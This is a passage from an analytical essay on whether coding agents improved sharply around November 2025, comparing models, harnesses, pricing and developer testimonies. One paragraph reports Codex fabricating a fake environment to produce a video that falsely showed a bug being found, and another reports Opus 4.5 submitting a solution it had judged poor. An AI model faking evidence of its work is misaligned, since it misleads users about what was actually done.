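He dates the first of these to June and July 2026, with what he calls Fable-class models. With these, he says, a user who defines a goal and supplies the necessary tools can leave the model to solve the problem by brute force. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, but US export controls made it unavailable three days later, and Willison didn't get it back until 1 July. When he asked it to help with a display fault in the Safari browser, it investigated by building its own logging server and a way of taking screenshots. In a later test, he gave Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, where something was beeping, and they located the source to within about 40 centimetres.

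Willison places the next turning point in September and October, for 3D modelling and game design. His criteria are that models can produce credible 3D versions of almost anything a user requests, and that they can make games that are fun to play with very little guidance. Models had been able to make something that looked like a game for some time. In August, Willison had Fable 5 build a raccoon heist game, which played poorly. A version from GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was better but became dull after about 90 seconds. In a September talk, he reassured his audience that making a game fun was still a job for people.

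Willison soon had to withdraw this. He told Opus 5.5 to make his strategy game "a LOT more fun", and the model spent 12 hours playtesting and rebalancing it. He found the result deeply entertaining. *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (Willison, 2026) describes four games he built without looking at the code, including a spot-the-difference puzzle about trees that needed only one prompt. He admitted he had not studied this exhaustively, and thought GPT-6 Astra was not quite as good at it. The evidence is mainly his own enjoyment, although several people he met at a conference had similar experiences.

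Willison can't yet tell whether Fable 5.2 is an inflection point or another incremental improvement, and he was similarly unsure about Opus 4.5 on the day of its release. Fable 5.2 would count as an inflection point if it could build any software that a person can imagine and describe clearly. Willison says this matches his experience, and in three weeks he published three new versions of Datasette and five of LLM, another of his tools.

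On Epoch AI's index, the Fable-class threshold is no easier to see than the November one. Fable 5 scored 162.5, less than a point above the record GPT-5.5 Pro set in April. Willison's inflection points don't coincide with jumps in general ability, except possibly for the game models and Fable 5.2, which came out while the index was rising quickly.

### Why steady progress produces turning points

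If AI improves steadily and different jobs require different levels of ability, people will keep discovering that it has become good enough for something new, without any break in the trend. Faster progress makes these turning points more frequent. Suppose there is a threshold at every fifth point on Epoch AI's index. At 14 points a year, the best models would cross one about every four months. At 6 points a year, the pace of models without reasoning, they would cross one every ten months.

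Companies also release steady progress in steps, as separate models. An agent may improve a little every week inside a laboratory, but customers get several months of improvement on one day. If that improvement makes the agent good enough for a customer's needs, the new model appears to have caused a sudden change.

Willison's record fits this account well. In October 2025, before either of the November models he cites was released, he credited Claude 4 and GPT-5 with making coding agents effective. Counting that one, he identified four thresholds between the spring of 2025 and the autumn of 2026, and perhaps a fifth. One explanation is that a developer who tries and writes about every major model will always have a new candidate. His doubts about Fable 5.2 suggest that he doesn't give the label to every model he likes, but they also show how hard it is to recognise a turning point from a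 few weeks of good results. On this view, November 2025 was just the point at which steadily improving AI became good enough for ordinary programming.

November could be special because so many tasks were just beyond the older models' abilities. Ordinary programming is much more common than most of the work affected by the other crossings. Willison wrote that Opus 4.5 was right about most of the coding problems he faced every day, whereas his October discovery changed a hobby. If 900 out of 1,000 developers fix bugs every week and 20 make games, a model that becomes reliable at fixing bugs changes 45 times as many people's work as one that becomes good at making games, even if the two improvements are the same size on a benchmark.

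This is a reasonable defence, but the benchmark trends can't confirm it, because they don't measure how many people have work at each level of difficulty. Revenue is a slightly better guide. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in the part of 2026 he could measure. That fits a product becoming useful to many more customers, but it could also come from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so overall growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company grows any faster than before.

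O'Shei would reserve the term "inflection point" for changes in the architecture of software systems or the economics of running them. A new capability might let developers remove defensive scaffolding, make it practical to run models locally, or turn an agent from an experimental script into a service that others can audit. Such changes are rare because tools, evaluation and governance have to mature along with the model. He warns that teams which treat every better model as a structural shift will keep rewriting their software.

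O'Shei doesn't apply this test to November 2025, and Willison's JustHTML port gives a mixed result. Willison stopped watching the agent closely and left it alone for hours, which is a real change in how a developer can organise a job, but he kept the tests and automatic checks. O'Shei also proposes looking back over a year and asking "which failures quietly stopped happening". The stupid mistakes Willison mentioned at PyCon would be evidence for a November turning point if other developers had stopped seeing them at the same time.

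## Better models, better tools, lower prices or free time

Between late November 2025 and New Year, Anthropic released a new model, updated Claude Code, cut the price of Opus by two thirds and removed its usage caps. Then many developers had a week or two off work. Any of these changes could make coding agents seem suddenly better, and they probably reinforced one another. They lead to different expectations, though:

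| Possible cause | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| Better models | A new model beats an old one in the same harness |
| Better tools | An old model improves when its harness is updated |
| A better fit between the two | A new model gains most in the harness its maker built |
| Lower prices and higher limits | Developers who already paid for the most expensive models notice little |
| Free time | Developers change their minds after the holidays, and might have done so with an older model too |

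### New models in the same harness

Willison told Lenny's Newsletter that the November models came from a year of reinforcement learning on code. If better models caused the change, a developer who changed only the model, not the harness, should still have noticed it.

*CLI-Gym* (2026), a paper about training agents for command-line work, collects results from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. In OpenHands, an open-source harness, Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.6% and Opus 4.5 scored 51.9%. Anthropic had measured the same 9.3-point lead in a different harness, Terminus-2, so the improvement didn't depend on Claude Code.

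The best scores in any harness were 42.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 57.8% for Opus 4.5, a difference of 15 points. On these figures, the model alone accounts for about three-fifths of the gain, and finding a harness that suits it accounts for the rest. This split is rough, because the best score among many leaderboard entries is usually partly due to luck. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that across the leaderboard, newer generations of models often score more than 10% higher, but the same model's score can also vary widely between harnesses.

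OpenAI's models improved in Codex too, though the larger step again came in December. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents 39 tasks that involved reproducing a scientific paper's results from its code and data. In Codex, at the same reasoning setting, GPT-5 completed 33 tasks, GPT-5.1 34 and GPT-5.2 37, though differences this small could be due to chance.

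These results support Willison's view that the models were better, but they can't show that reinforcement learning was the reason, because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 belong to different product lines and probably differ in size as well as training. Testing his explanation would require two versions of one model, one trained with the extra coding tasks and one without, which only the companies could make.

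### What changed in Claude Code and Codex

In *November Inflection*, Fowler gives particular credit to Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness". The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* goes further and argues that much of the practical improvement in this period came from harnesses rather than models. The main changes to the two harnesses that autumn were:

- In October, Anthropic launched a web version of Claude Code.
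- On 19 November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for long jobs in Codex.
- On 24 November, Anthropic changed Claude Code's Plan Mode. The agent now asks clarifying questions first and then writes a plan that the developer can edit.
- On the same day, Anthropic added Claude Code to its desktop app, where a developer can run several sessions at once.

The new Plan Mode could have made agents follow instructions better even with the same model. If a developer asks for a refund button, the agent can ask whether to refund the full price or the discounted one, instead of guessing.

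Harnesses also changed in many smaller ways. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five open-source harnesses, including Codex, averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. The researchers also ran 35 successive releases of another harness, Qwen Code, with the same model on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The later releases did not fix significantly more bugs, but they used nearly twice as many tokens.

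Ben Sghaier and colleagues also report that users usually blame the model when an update makes an agent worse. This mistake is easy to make because harnesses can update automatically. Developers could just as easily have credited Opus 4.5 with an improvement that came from Claude Code.

### A year-old release of Claude Code

In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Liu and Han tested seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. They also repeated identical runs to measure how much results varied by chance. On the 45 hardest bugs in SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same agent. Switching models changed 26%.

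In a side experiment, they ran Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, in a Claude Code release from 1 September 2025. It fixed 34 of the 45 bugs, compared with 36, 35 and 35 in three runs with a release about a year newer. The updates in between, including all those from autumn 2025, made almost no difference to how many bugs Opus 5 fixed. The old release doesn't switch on extended reasoning by default, so the model generated only about a quarter as much text with it, at less than half the cost.

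The updates could still have helped Opus 4.5, because a weaker model may depend more on its harness. *RoadmapBench* (2026), a benchmark based on software version upgrades, gives some support for this. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.3% in one harness and 32.2% in another, while the scores of weaker models changed by 3 to 10 points. Opus 5 also had little room to improve in Liu and Han's test, since eight of the 45 bugs were not fixed by any model in any harness in the first round. Liu and Han also calculate that a test with just 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time.

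### METR's tests of Claude Code and Codex

METR found in November 2025 that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did worse in Codex than in METR's own harness, with an estimated 50% time horizon of under an hour rather than 2 hours 42 minutes. METR called the finding preliminary because it had not used exactly the same tasks in both, and it suspected that Codex was designed for somewhat different work. The result is evidence against the idea that Codex made the new OpenAI model much more capable, but the comparison did not include Opus 4.5 or Claude Code.

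METR tested that combination three months later in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which compares Claude Code with ReAct, a harness that adds very little to the basic loop. To allow for chance, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamplings of the data. Opus 4.5's horizon was longer in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of them, which is practically a tie. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's harness in only 14.5% of resamplings. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its horizon.

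The essay that credited harnesses complained that METR never tests models in Claude Code or Codex, but a commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* pointed out that METR had done so.

METR's comparison includes Opus 4.5, but it doesn't compare that model with an older one, or Claude Code before and after the November update. It also tested the agents without a user. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering to do more, such as committing its changes, although nobody was there to reply. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, reached the last step before identifying the solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. A developer who read the plan might have caught the problem much earlier.

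The updates to Claude Code may therefore have helped people who worked with the agent, even if they did little for an agent working alone. Those updates can't explain Willison's JustHTML port, which he ran in Codex with GPT-5.2 and mostly left unattended.

### Models that suit one harness

A new model and a new harness might also work unusually well together. The first results that varied both seemed to show a very large effect of this kind. On 3 December 2025, the researchers behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. CORE-Bench is the original version of the scientific tasks that Nadgir and colleagues later corrected. The researchers had results for four Claude models in Claude Code and in CORE-Agent, a harness of their own:

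| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5 by 16 points in Claude Code but did slightly worse than Sonnet in CORE-Agent, so someone who had used only that harness would have seen no progress. The researchers suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

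The gap between the harnesses later shrank from 36 percentage points to 8. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors in the original tasks, and 20 tasks that agents could solve by a shortcut. On the corrected set of 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 completed 35 in Claude Code and 32 in CORE-Agent. The remaining gap could easily be chance, and only the Claude Code run used extended reasoning. Nadgir and colleagues did not retest Sonnet 4.5, so we can't tell from their results whether Opus 4.5 benefited more from Claude Code than its predecessor did.

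Some models do depend heavily on their harness. On the same corrected tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 95% in Codex but only 51% in CORE-Agent. In *RealCLI* (2026), two later models each did better on command-line tasks in their own company's harness than in the rival's. Opus 5 scored 58.2 in Claude Code and 46.5 in Codex, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.5 in Codex and 44.6 in Claude Code. But Opus 5 scored highest in Terminus-2, which belongs to neither company, and Liu and Han found no clear advantage for Claude Code with the newer Opus 5.5.

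Part of the improvement may have come from how well Opus 4.5 worked with Claude Code, but the evidence for a large effect comes mainly from a faulty benchmark. The evidence that the model itself improved is stronger, because the improvement also appears in OpenHands and Terminus-2.

### A cheaper Opus

Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, down from $15 and $75 for earlier Opus models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* attributes the cut to growing price pressure. Anthropic also removed the usage caps that had applied only to Opus. It raised the overall limits on its Max and Team Premium plans so that subscribers could use about as many Opus tokens as they had been able to use with Sonnet. One early customer said Opus models had been "cost prohibitive" until then.

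Before November, Anthropic's best coding model was already available at Sonnet prices. Sonnet 4.5, released in late September, scored 42.6% in OpenHands, compared with 36.9% for the more expensive Opus 4.1, and it was 20 points ahead in Claude Code on the original CORE-Bench tasks. These results don't fit well with the idea that some developers were impressed in November simply because they could finally afford the top model their better-funded colleagues already used. But a developer who had only tried free or older tools could still have been using a top model for the first time.

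The price cut probably mattered more because it made Opus 4.5 affordable for everyday work. According to the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*, running all 45 tasks in Claude Code cost $68 with Sonnet 4.5, $87 with Opus 4.5 and $332 with Opus 4.1. At the old Opus prices, the Opus 4.5 run would have cost about $261, nearly four times as much as the Sonnet 4.5 run. Opus 4.5 solved seven more tasks than Sonnet 4.5 for an extra $19 at the new prices.

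Opus 4.5 could be cheaper than Sonnet 4.5 on some work. Anthropic reported that, at medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens. Work that cost $15 in output tokens with Sonnet 4.5 would then cost $6 with Opus 4.5. The saving on a whole job would be smaller because Opus input tokens cost more.

None of this helps explain why Codex users noticed a change, and it doesn't explain Willison's own experience very well either. He called the new price "a big relief" on launch day, but he was already paying $100 a month for Claude and using Claude Code heavily in October.

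### Time off and doubled limits

Willison and Fowler both say the December holidays played a part. Fowler says that people who had been too busy with their jobs to experiment with AI had a couple of weeks to try the new models.

The companies also made it easier to experiment. Anthropic's *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* (2025) doubled usage limits from 25 to 31 December for individual Pro and Max subscribers, including people who signed up that week, but excluded Team and Enterprise plans. OpenAI reset Codex's limits and doubled them until 1 January, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI and Anthropic Ease AI Limits This Holiday Season*. On 7 January, Fields (2026) reported in *What's going on with Claude Code usage limits?* that Claude Code users were complaining about tighter limits after the offer ended.

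Higher usage limits can change how an agent seems to perform. When Willison reached his limit during the JustHTML port on 14 December, the agent sat idle for 39 minutes until he told it to continue. A developer who tried the same port two weeks later, with twice the allowance, might have seen it finish without stopping.

The work people do on holiday also suits agents. A holiday project is often small and new, with no old code to break and no colleagues to review the result. An agent that struggles with a company's billing system may do very well on an app for tracking houseplants, and the developer may credit the new model for the difference.

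People who had been away from these tools also saw many months of progress at once. METR originally estimated that Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon was nearly five times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and about twice as long as GPT-5's. A developer who had last tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February would therefore have seen a larger jump than one who had used GPT-5 since August.

The holidays convincingly explain why so many developers changed their minds in January, but they don't explain what Willison saw. He had been using agents almost every day, and he ran the port 11 days before Christmas, without help from either company's holiday offer.

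### A blind comparison

Separating these causes would take a trial of the older Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Opus 4.5 in the same release of Claude Code. Two developers of similar experience would do the same everyday jobs, one with each model. Neither would know which model they had, and both would have the same usage limits. For each job, they would record whether the agent did what they asked and how long they spent checking and correcting its work. A reviewer who also didn't know which model had written the code would look for faults the developers had missed.

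Price, free time and excitement about a new release would then be the same for both models. Each of the tests above lacks at least one of these conditions. Most have no users, and Willison knew which model he was using when he went back to Sonnet 4.5 just before Opus 4.5 was released.

A medium-sized company could afford such a trial. If Sonnet 4.5 gets 75% of jobs right and Opus 4.5 gets 85%, about 250 jobs with each model would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Twenty developers could complete those 500 jobs by doing 25 each.

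The experiment could also test the harness by running half of the jobs in a Claude Code release from before the autumn updates. If Opus 4.5 beat the other model in both releases, the improvement would be due to the model. If both models did better in the newer release, it would be due to the updates. If Opus 4.5 beat the other model only in the newer release, it would be due to the combination of the two. Detecting a 10-point effect from the combination would take roughly four times as many jobs, or about 2,000 in all.

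Hiding the model's name may not be enough, because developers might recognize a model by its speed or writing style. They should therefore guess at the end which model they used. If most guess correctly, their expectations could have influenced the results.

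## What other developers reported

Without a blind trial, the best evidence about agents in everyday work comes from developers' accounts of their own work. Many of them agree with Willison that something changed in the winter of 2025, but they date the change to different months, and one of the most widely quoted accounts describes a much bigger change than he did.

### Andrej Karpathy's December

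Andrej Karpathy is an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI and Tesla, and he coined the term "vibe coding". In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI agents "just don't work". Three months later, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he said he had done about 80% of his coding by hand and 20% with agents in November, and the reverse in December. He called this the biggest change to his workflow in roughly two decades of programming.

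In a February post that Willison (2026) quoted, Karpathy wrote that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". His example was a dashboard for analysing video. He described the job in plain English, and the agent finished it in 30 minutes. He said it would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* links his change of mind to Opus 4.5 and "Codex 5.2", presumably the version of GPT-5.2 tuned for Codex.

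Karpathy's account differs from Willison's in two ways. Willison called the new models incrementally better, while Karpathy said the change had not been gradual. Willison also thought the older agents mostly worked, and Karpathy's own figures fit that view better, because a programmer who gives agents a fifth of the work in November must be getting something out of them. Karpathy's October complaints also covered poor memory and unreliable handling of complex computer tasks, so they are a weak baseline for judging coding agents.

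Karpathy advised people to watch agents "like a hawk" when working on code that matters. The agents no longer made simple syntax errors, but he still saw them build on wrong assumptions they hadn't checked, and write 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

### Sceptics who changed their minds

Max Woolf, a data scientist in San Francisco, had publicly doubted that coding agents were worth the trouble. He tested Opus 4.5 within days of its release. He started with a script to collect data about YouTube videos, and it worked the first time. By February he was using agents to write a Rust version of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning. Willison quotes Woolf as saying that Opus 4.5 and its successors are "an order of magnitude better" than coding models released only months before.

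Woolf had been asking new models for a word cloud program in Rust for years and getting half-finished ones, so he had a basis for comparison. But besides changing models, he wrote a long file of standing instructions for the agent, gave it much more detailed prompts, and switched to Claude Code from GitHub Copilot, where he had used Sonnet 4.5. He suspected that the instruction file might be the main difference between people who get good results and people who don't.

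Chris Ashworth created QLab, a Mac program that runs lighting and sound in theatres. In a TikTok video that Willison transcribed in January 2026, he said he had tried AI tools now and then for two years and thought they were garbage each time. A few weeks before the video, he tried again and used Claude Code to build a polished lighting design application in a few days. It has an audience of three people, so he could never have justified writing it by hand. Willison calls this Ashworth's "Claude Opus moment", although Ashworth doesn't name a model in the transcribed passage. Ashworth was still terrified by programmers who ship code they haven't looked at.

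Paul Ford, a writer who once ran the software consultancy Postlight, wrote in a *New York Times* essay that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November (excerpted in Willison, 2026). He used it to finish side projects that had sat in folders for a decade or more, rebuild a personal website, and convert a difficult data set for a friend. He would once have charged $350,000 for the data job, but that price would have covered several months of design, coding and testing by a team, and he describes the agent's output as possibly "flawed, but credible".

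The journalist Casey Newton can't really program, but for some time he had asked each major new model to build him a simple piece of software, and he never got anything useful. With Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, according to Platformer's *Claude Code for writers*, he made a personal website in about an hour that was far better than what he had managed with the website builder Squarespace. Claude still made outright errors that he had to correct. Because Newton had tested each major release, he wasn't seeing a year of progress all at once.

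In *My personal tipping point* (2026), a developer says the working week of 12 to 16 January 2026 was the first in which agents wrote most of the code. Adding menus to a data-processing tool, so that colleagues who don't program could use it more easily, took 30 minutes with a library the developer had never used. The developer ran agents in both Claude Code and OpenCode, always with Opus 4.5, which makes it less likely that one harness explains the change. The developer felt "a strong sense of dread" about losing work to AI, and so had little reason to exaggerate what the tools could do.

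Other developers who adopted coding agents say less about what changed. *No Human Will Read This Code* (2026) describes how its author, a developer, had been sure that agents would slow him down, until his team held a hackathon in late 2025. Adam Tornhill, who has programmed for almost four decades, wrote his last lines of code by hand "sometime in late 2025". Fowler quotes him in *November Inflection*, but Tornhill doesn't name a month or a model, and he didn't notice the moment when it came.

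### Tobias Lütke's contribution record

In March 2026 Willison published a chart of the previous year's GitHub activity for Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify. It shows 1,658 contributions, sparse from June to November and much denser from December to February. Willison attributes the increase to the November models.

The chart has an advantage over the other reports because it records what Lütke did and doesn't depend on his memory. But it can't show which model he used or how good the code was. Agents also tend to commit their work often. When Lütke set an agent to speed up Liquid, Shopify's template software, the pull request contained 93 commits from about 120 automated experiments. A programmer working by hand might have made the same changes in far fewer commits, so part of the rise may come from how often agents commit.

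The Liquid project is stronger evidence than the chart. Hundreds of people had worked on its code over 20 years, while most of the other successes were small or new projects. The agent's changes made Liquid 53% faster on its benchmarks. But the agent could check every attempt because Liquid came with 974 unit tests and a script that measured speed, and inherited code often has neither.

### Developers who had already switched

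Some programmers had largely stopped coding by hand months before November. Armin Ronacher, who left the software company Sentry in 2025 to start his own, announced in June that he was using Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off". On 22 December, four weeks after the release of Opus 4.5, he still gave June as the time he felt confident enough to say so (Ronacher, 2025, *A Year Of Vibes*). *The last line of code I ever wrote* (2026) also gives June 2025 as the month its author stopped coding by hand, and reports more than 2,000 commits to personal projects since then, all written by AI.

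That same month, *Baby steps into semi-automatic coding* (2025) described how a developer produced 11,000 lines of working code in a week with an agent. The code wasn't great, and the developer needed a careful routine to produce it. These reports contradict Karpathy's claim that agents basically didn't work before December. They fit Willison's premise that older agents mostly worked, and they suggest that some developers had reached their own turning points by the summer.

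*An AI Odyssey, Part 4* reports two improvements, one in the summer of 2025 and another in December and January. Its author roughly estimates that agents helped with 20% of the coding effort in August and about 60% after the second improvement. By this account, November's models were one large improvement among several.

### The case that coding is not solved

The slogan that coding is solved goes well beyond Willison's claim. Some of the strongest statements came from employees of the companies that sell the models. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had largely stopped coding by hand, and that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, said AI wrote 100% of his code. Hourigan (2026), in *The Space Between 'Coding Is Solved' and Monday Morning*, thinks Cherny is right about Anthropic but says most engineering organisations get very different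 results from the same tools.

Alex Ewerlöf, who has built his own harness and products based on language models, wrote the most forceful reply, *Coding is NOT solved* (2026). He accepts that agents have made new code much cheaper, but says that most of the cost of software that runs at scale lies in maintenance, reliability, security and the ability to handle growth. He argues that the software will eventually fail in a way the AI can't repair, and that a team that never understood its code won't be able to work out what the system is doing. He adds that the team can't pass the blame to the AI, because a court can't fine or imprison it.

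Ewerlöf lists four cases in which nobody strictly needs to read the code: personal software, prototypes, throwaway automation whose results a person can check, and malicious attacks. Elsewhere, he thinks the effort spent on review should depend on how many people a fault would affect, how far it could spread and how soon someone would notice it. Most of the successes above fall into his first two cases. A mistake on Newton's website would mostly embarrass Newton, and Ashworth's application had three users.

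The essay reached second place on the forum Hacker News and drew 476 comments within three days. Ewerlöf judged the response overwhelmingly positive.

Large old systems are harder mainly because changing them requires knowledge of the organisation. Mastykarz (2026), in *"Coding is solved" misses the point*, gives the example of adding a button in a mature organisation, where the developer first has to find out which team owns that part of the product, whether a suitable service already exists, what the security rules are and why nobody built the button before. Much of that knowledge isn't in the code, so an agent can't find it by searching the files. Mastykarz says this is why a model can feel magical on a weekend project and "merely helpful" inside a company.

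Tornhill, one of the developers whose reports support Willison's claim, makes a similar point about neglected code. Craft Conference's *Adam Tornhill* (2026) describes a talk about early gains from AI that disappear as complexity grows. According to Swimm's *Understanding Code Quality and AI Compatibility with Adam Tornhill*, he says that agents working on unhealthy old code often raise the number of defects by 40% to 50% without speeding up development. Tornhill has a commercial interest in this result because he founded CodeScene, which sells a measure of code health, but he has no obvious reason to underrate agents, since they write all his code.

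Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer tool curl, asked in November 2026 whether the AI-made Rust rewrites of it that people had published would keep up with the original. In a passage Willison quoted, he said that curl had since received a little over 200 bug fixes that none of the rewrites had, and that another month would bring 200 more. The same question applies to Willison's own ports, which started as copies of other people's projects at a single point in time.

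Agents can also make code harder to maintain. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* (2026) compares the agent with an engineer "who keeps writing hacks". The agent used simple text patterns to tell variables, theorems and definitions apart. These weren't enough, so it kept adding special rules. Each rule may fix the immediate problem but add another exception for the next developer to learn.

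Other critics have argued that writing code was never the main difficulty. Willison (2026) quoted David Abram, who had always struggled most with understanding systems, debugging and design, and thinks language models can solve none of these. This is too strong for debugging, because several of the coding benchmarks test bug fixing. *"Code was never the hard part" is an insult to all programmers* objects that if coding had been easy, companies would not have paid programmers so much to do it.

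The maintenance argument is a serious objection to the slogan but a much weaker one to Willison's claim, which left developers with plenty of checking to do. Ewerlöf's point about accountability would hold even for a perfect agent, so it isn't evidence of whether agents improved in November. Cherny himself, whom Willison quoted in September, said that code written by Claude can become a mess without many tests, automated reviews and other guardrails.

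Few critics say directly that they saw no improvement. In January 2026, Hacker News user terabytest wrote in *Do you have any evidence that agentic coding works?* that the success stories didn't match what he could achieve. He wanted code that a responsible architect would approve and that created more value than technical debt, the later work created by cutting corners. The post received 454 points. In a May discussion of Willison's PyCon talk, another user wondered whether the inflection point was partly marketing, since even newer models struggled to build him a game. By October, Willison had found models that could do this.

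The Lobsters forum thread *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail*, which facundoolano opened about Woolf's essay, contains the opposite objection. One commenter said that almost every model since the early days had given them good Rust programs on the first attempt. If so, Woolf's breakthrough was not new to some of his readers.

### How much the reports can show

Reports from former sceptics are stronger evidence because these developers had said publicly that agents weren't good enough, and retracting that is embarrassing. The most useful reports come from sceptics who also kept testing. Newton and Ashworth had both tried earlier tools and found them useless, so they could compare Opus 4.5 with what they remembered, whereas someone who first tried an agent in January can only report that agents were good by then.

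Readers still see a skewed sample. Suppose a new model changes the work of 50 developers out of 1,000. If half of those 50 and 2% of the other 950 write about it, readers will find 25 enthusiastic posts and 19 unimpressed ones. Most of the posts would then be enthusiastic, even though the model changed the work of only 5% of developers.

This bias exists after every release, so an unusual number of enthusiastic posts would still be some evidence of a change. *It's official* (2026) counts more than 1,000 mentions of Claude Code in Hacker News stories between 1 January and 15 February 2026, compared with 100 in six weeks of May and June 2025. But once a topic is popular, more people write about it, including people with nothing new to report. *My personal tipping point* opens by noting the buzz on social media, and Ashworth tried again because he had heard that programming was changing.

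Willison published his first note about an inflection point on 4 January. Every report he later collected from another developer under his "november-2025-inflection" tag appeared after that date, so the reports can't be treated as independent observations. The developers didn't necessarily copy him, and Woolf recalls similar stories online over Thanksgiving. Willison was also looking for posts that fit the tag, and a developer who noticed no change in November had no reason to appear there.

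Other developers' accounts only partly agree with Willison's. Newton, *My personal tipping point* and the hackathon convert all describe a change in late 2025 or January 2026, while Ronacher and *The last line of code I ever wrote* place theirs in June.

Developers' reports also depend on their standards. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the engineer Dan Luu looked into why some programmers rave about the tests that language models write. He found that the enthusiasts had previously done almost no testing, while people who cared about testing rated the same kind of work somewhere between worthless and marginally useful. Both groups can be honest, and a developer's praise for an agent may reflect the quality of the work it replaced as much as the quality of the agent's work.

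Luu also describes a failure that looked like a success. He asked Codex to find the change that introduced a bug, and it produced a video of the feature working before that change and failing after it. When he repeated the steps by hand, he found that Codex had built a fake environment to produce the video. Still, the experience made him want to use agents more. He isn't certain which model he was using. He places the episode in the middle of 2025 with "maybe 5.0 or 5.1", models that OpenAI released three months apart.

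None of these reports measures speed, and developers can badly misjudge how much time they save. The reports are better evidence of what developers began to delegate, which is closer to what Willison claimed.

### November, December or February

| Developer or post | When the change came | When they reported it | What they credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronacher | By June 2025 | June and December 2025 | Claude Code |
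| Ford | November 2025 | February 2026 | Claude Code |
| Woolf | Late November 2025 | February 2026 | Opus 4.5 and later models |
| Karpathy | December 2025 | January and February 2026 | Claude and Codex |
| *My personal tipping point* | 12–16 January 2026 | January 2026 | Opus 4.5 |
| *It's official* | 2026 | Early 2026 | Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and a better Claude Code |

Some of the disagreement arises because developers may be dating different events, such as a model's release, their first use of it or the point when they began to trust it. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, so if that model prompted Ford's surprise in November, he had used it for a week at most. Karpathy's December date could reflect the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December or a few weeks of getting used to Opus 4.5. The January dates fit people who experimented with the tools over the holidays and then started using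 them at work.

Later dates for the turning point may reflect newer models. *It's official* names Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and Woolf found that month's GPT-5.3-Codex substantially better than GPT-5.2-Codex. But *It's official* also lists Sonnet 4.5 among "the latest models in 2026", although it came out in September 2025 and Woolf and Willison treat it as the old standard.

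Developers can place a threshold crossing in different months because their thresholds differ. The reports are harder to reconcile with a sudden jump on 24 November, which heavy users of coding agents should have noticed within days. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who had used coding agents extensively for six to nine months, described a jump "over the last few weeks" in Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* and found it odd that the model behind it dated from November. Willison, another heavy user, couldn't confidently tell Opus 4.5 from Sonnet 4.5 on the weekend before Opus 4.5's release.

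Their delay suggests that heavy users learned what the new models could do by giving them larger jobs over several weeks. It also makes November too precise a date for the change in how developers worked. The reports support a period from late November to January, with an earlier group of developers converting the previous summer. No report could count against Willison's claim if his supporters accept any date from June to February as confirmation.

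## Adoption and productivity since November 2025

Willison's fourth premise is that the November models changed software engineering. Public code repositories are a broader record of such a change than developers' own accounts. Every commit has a date, an author and a message, and coding agents often leave traces in these fields.

### Counting agents in 180 million repositories

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million repositories from GitHub, GitLab and other sites. They looked for four kinds of trace:

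- commits from an account that belongs to the agent;
- a signature in the commit message, such as a line naming Claude as co-author;
- a tag such as "(aider)" after the developer's name;
- a configuration file such as CLAUDE.md, which holds standing instructions for an agent.

The count of agent commits depends on which traces a researcher includes. In the archive's October 2025 snapshot, a search for Claude's own account found 28,154 commits. Including commits with a Claude signature in the message raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many. Even this is probably too low, because developers can turn the signature off or commit the agent's work themselves.

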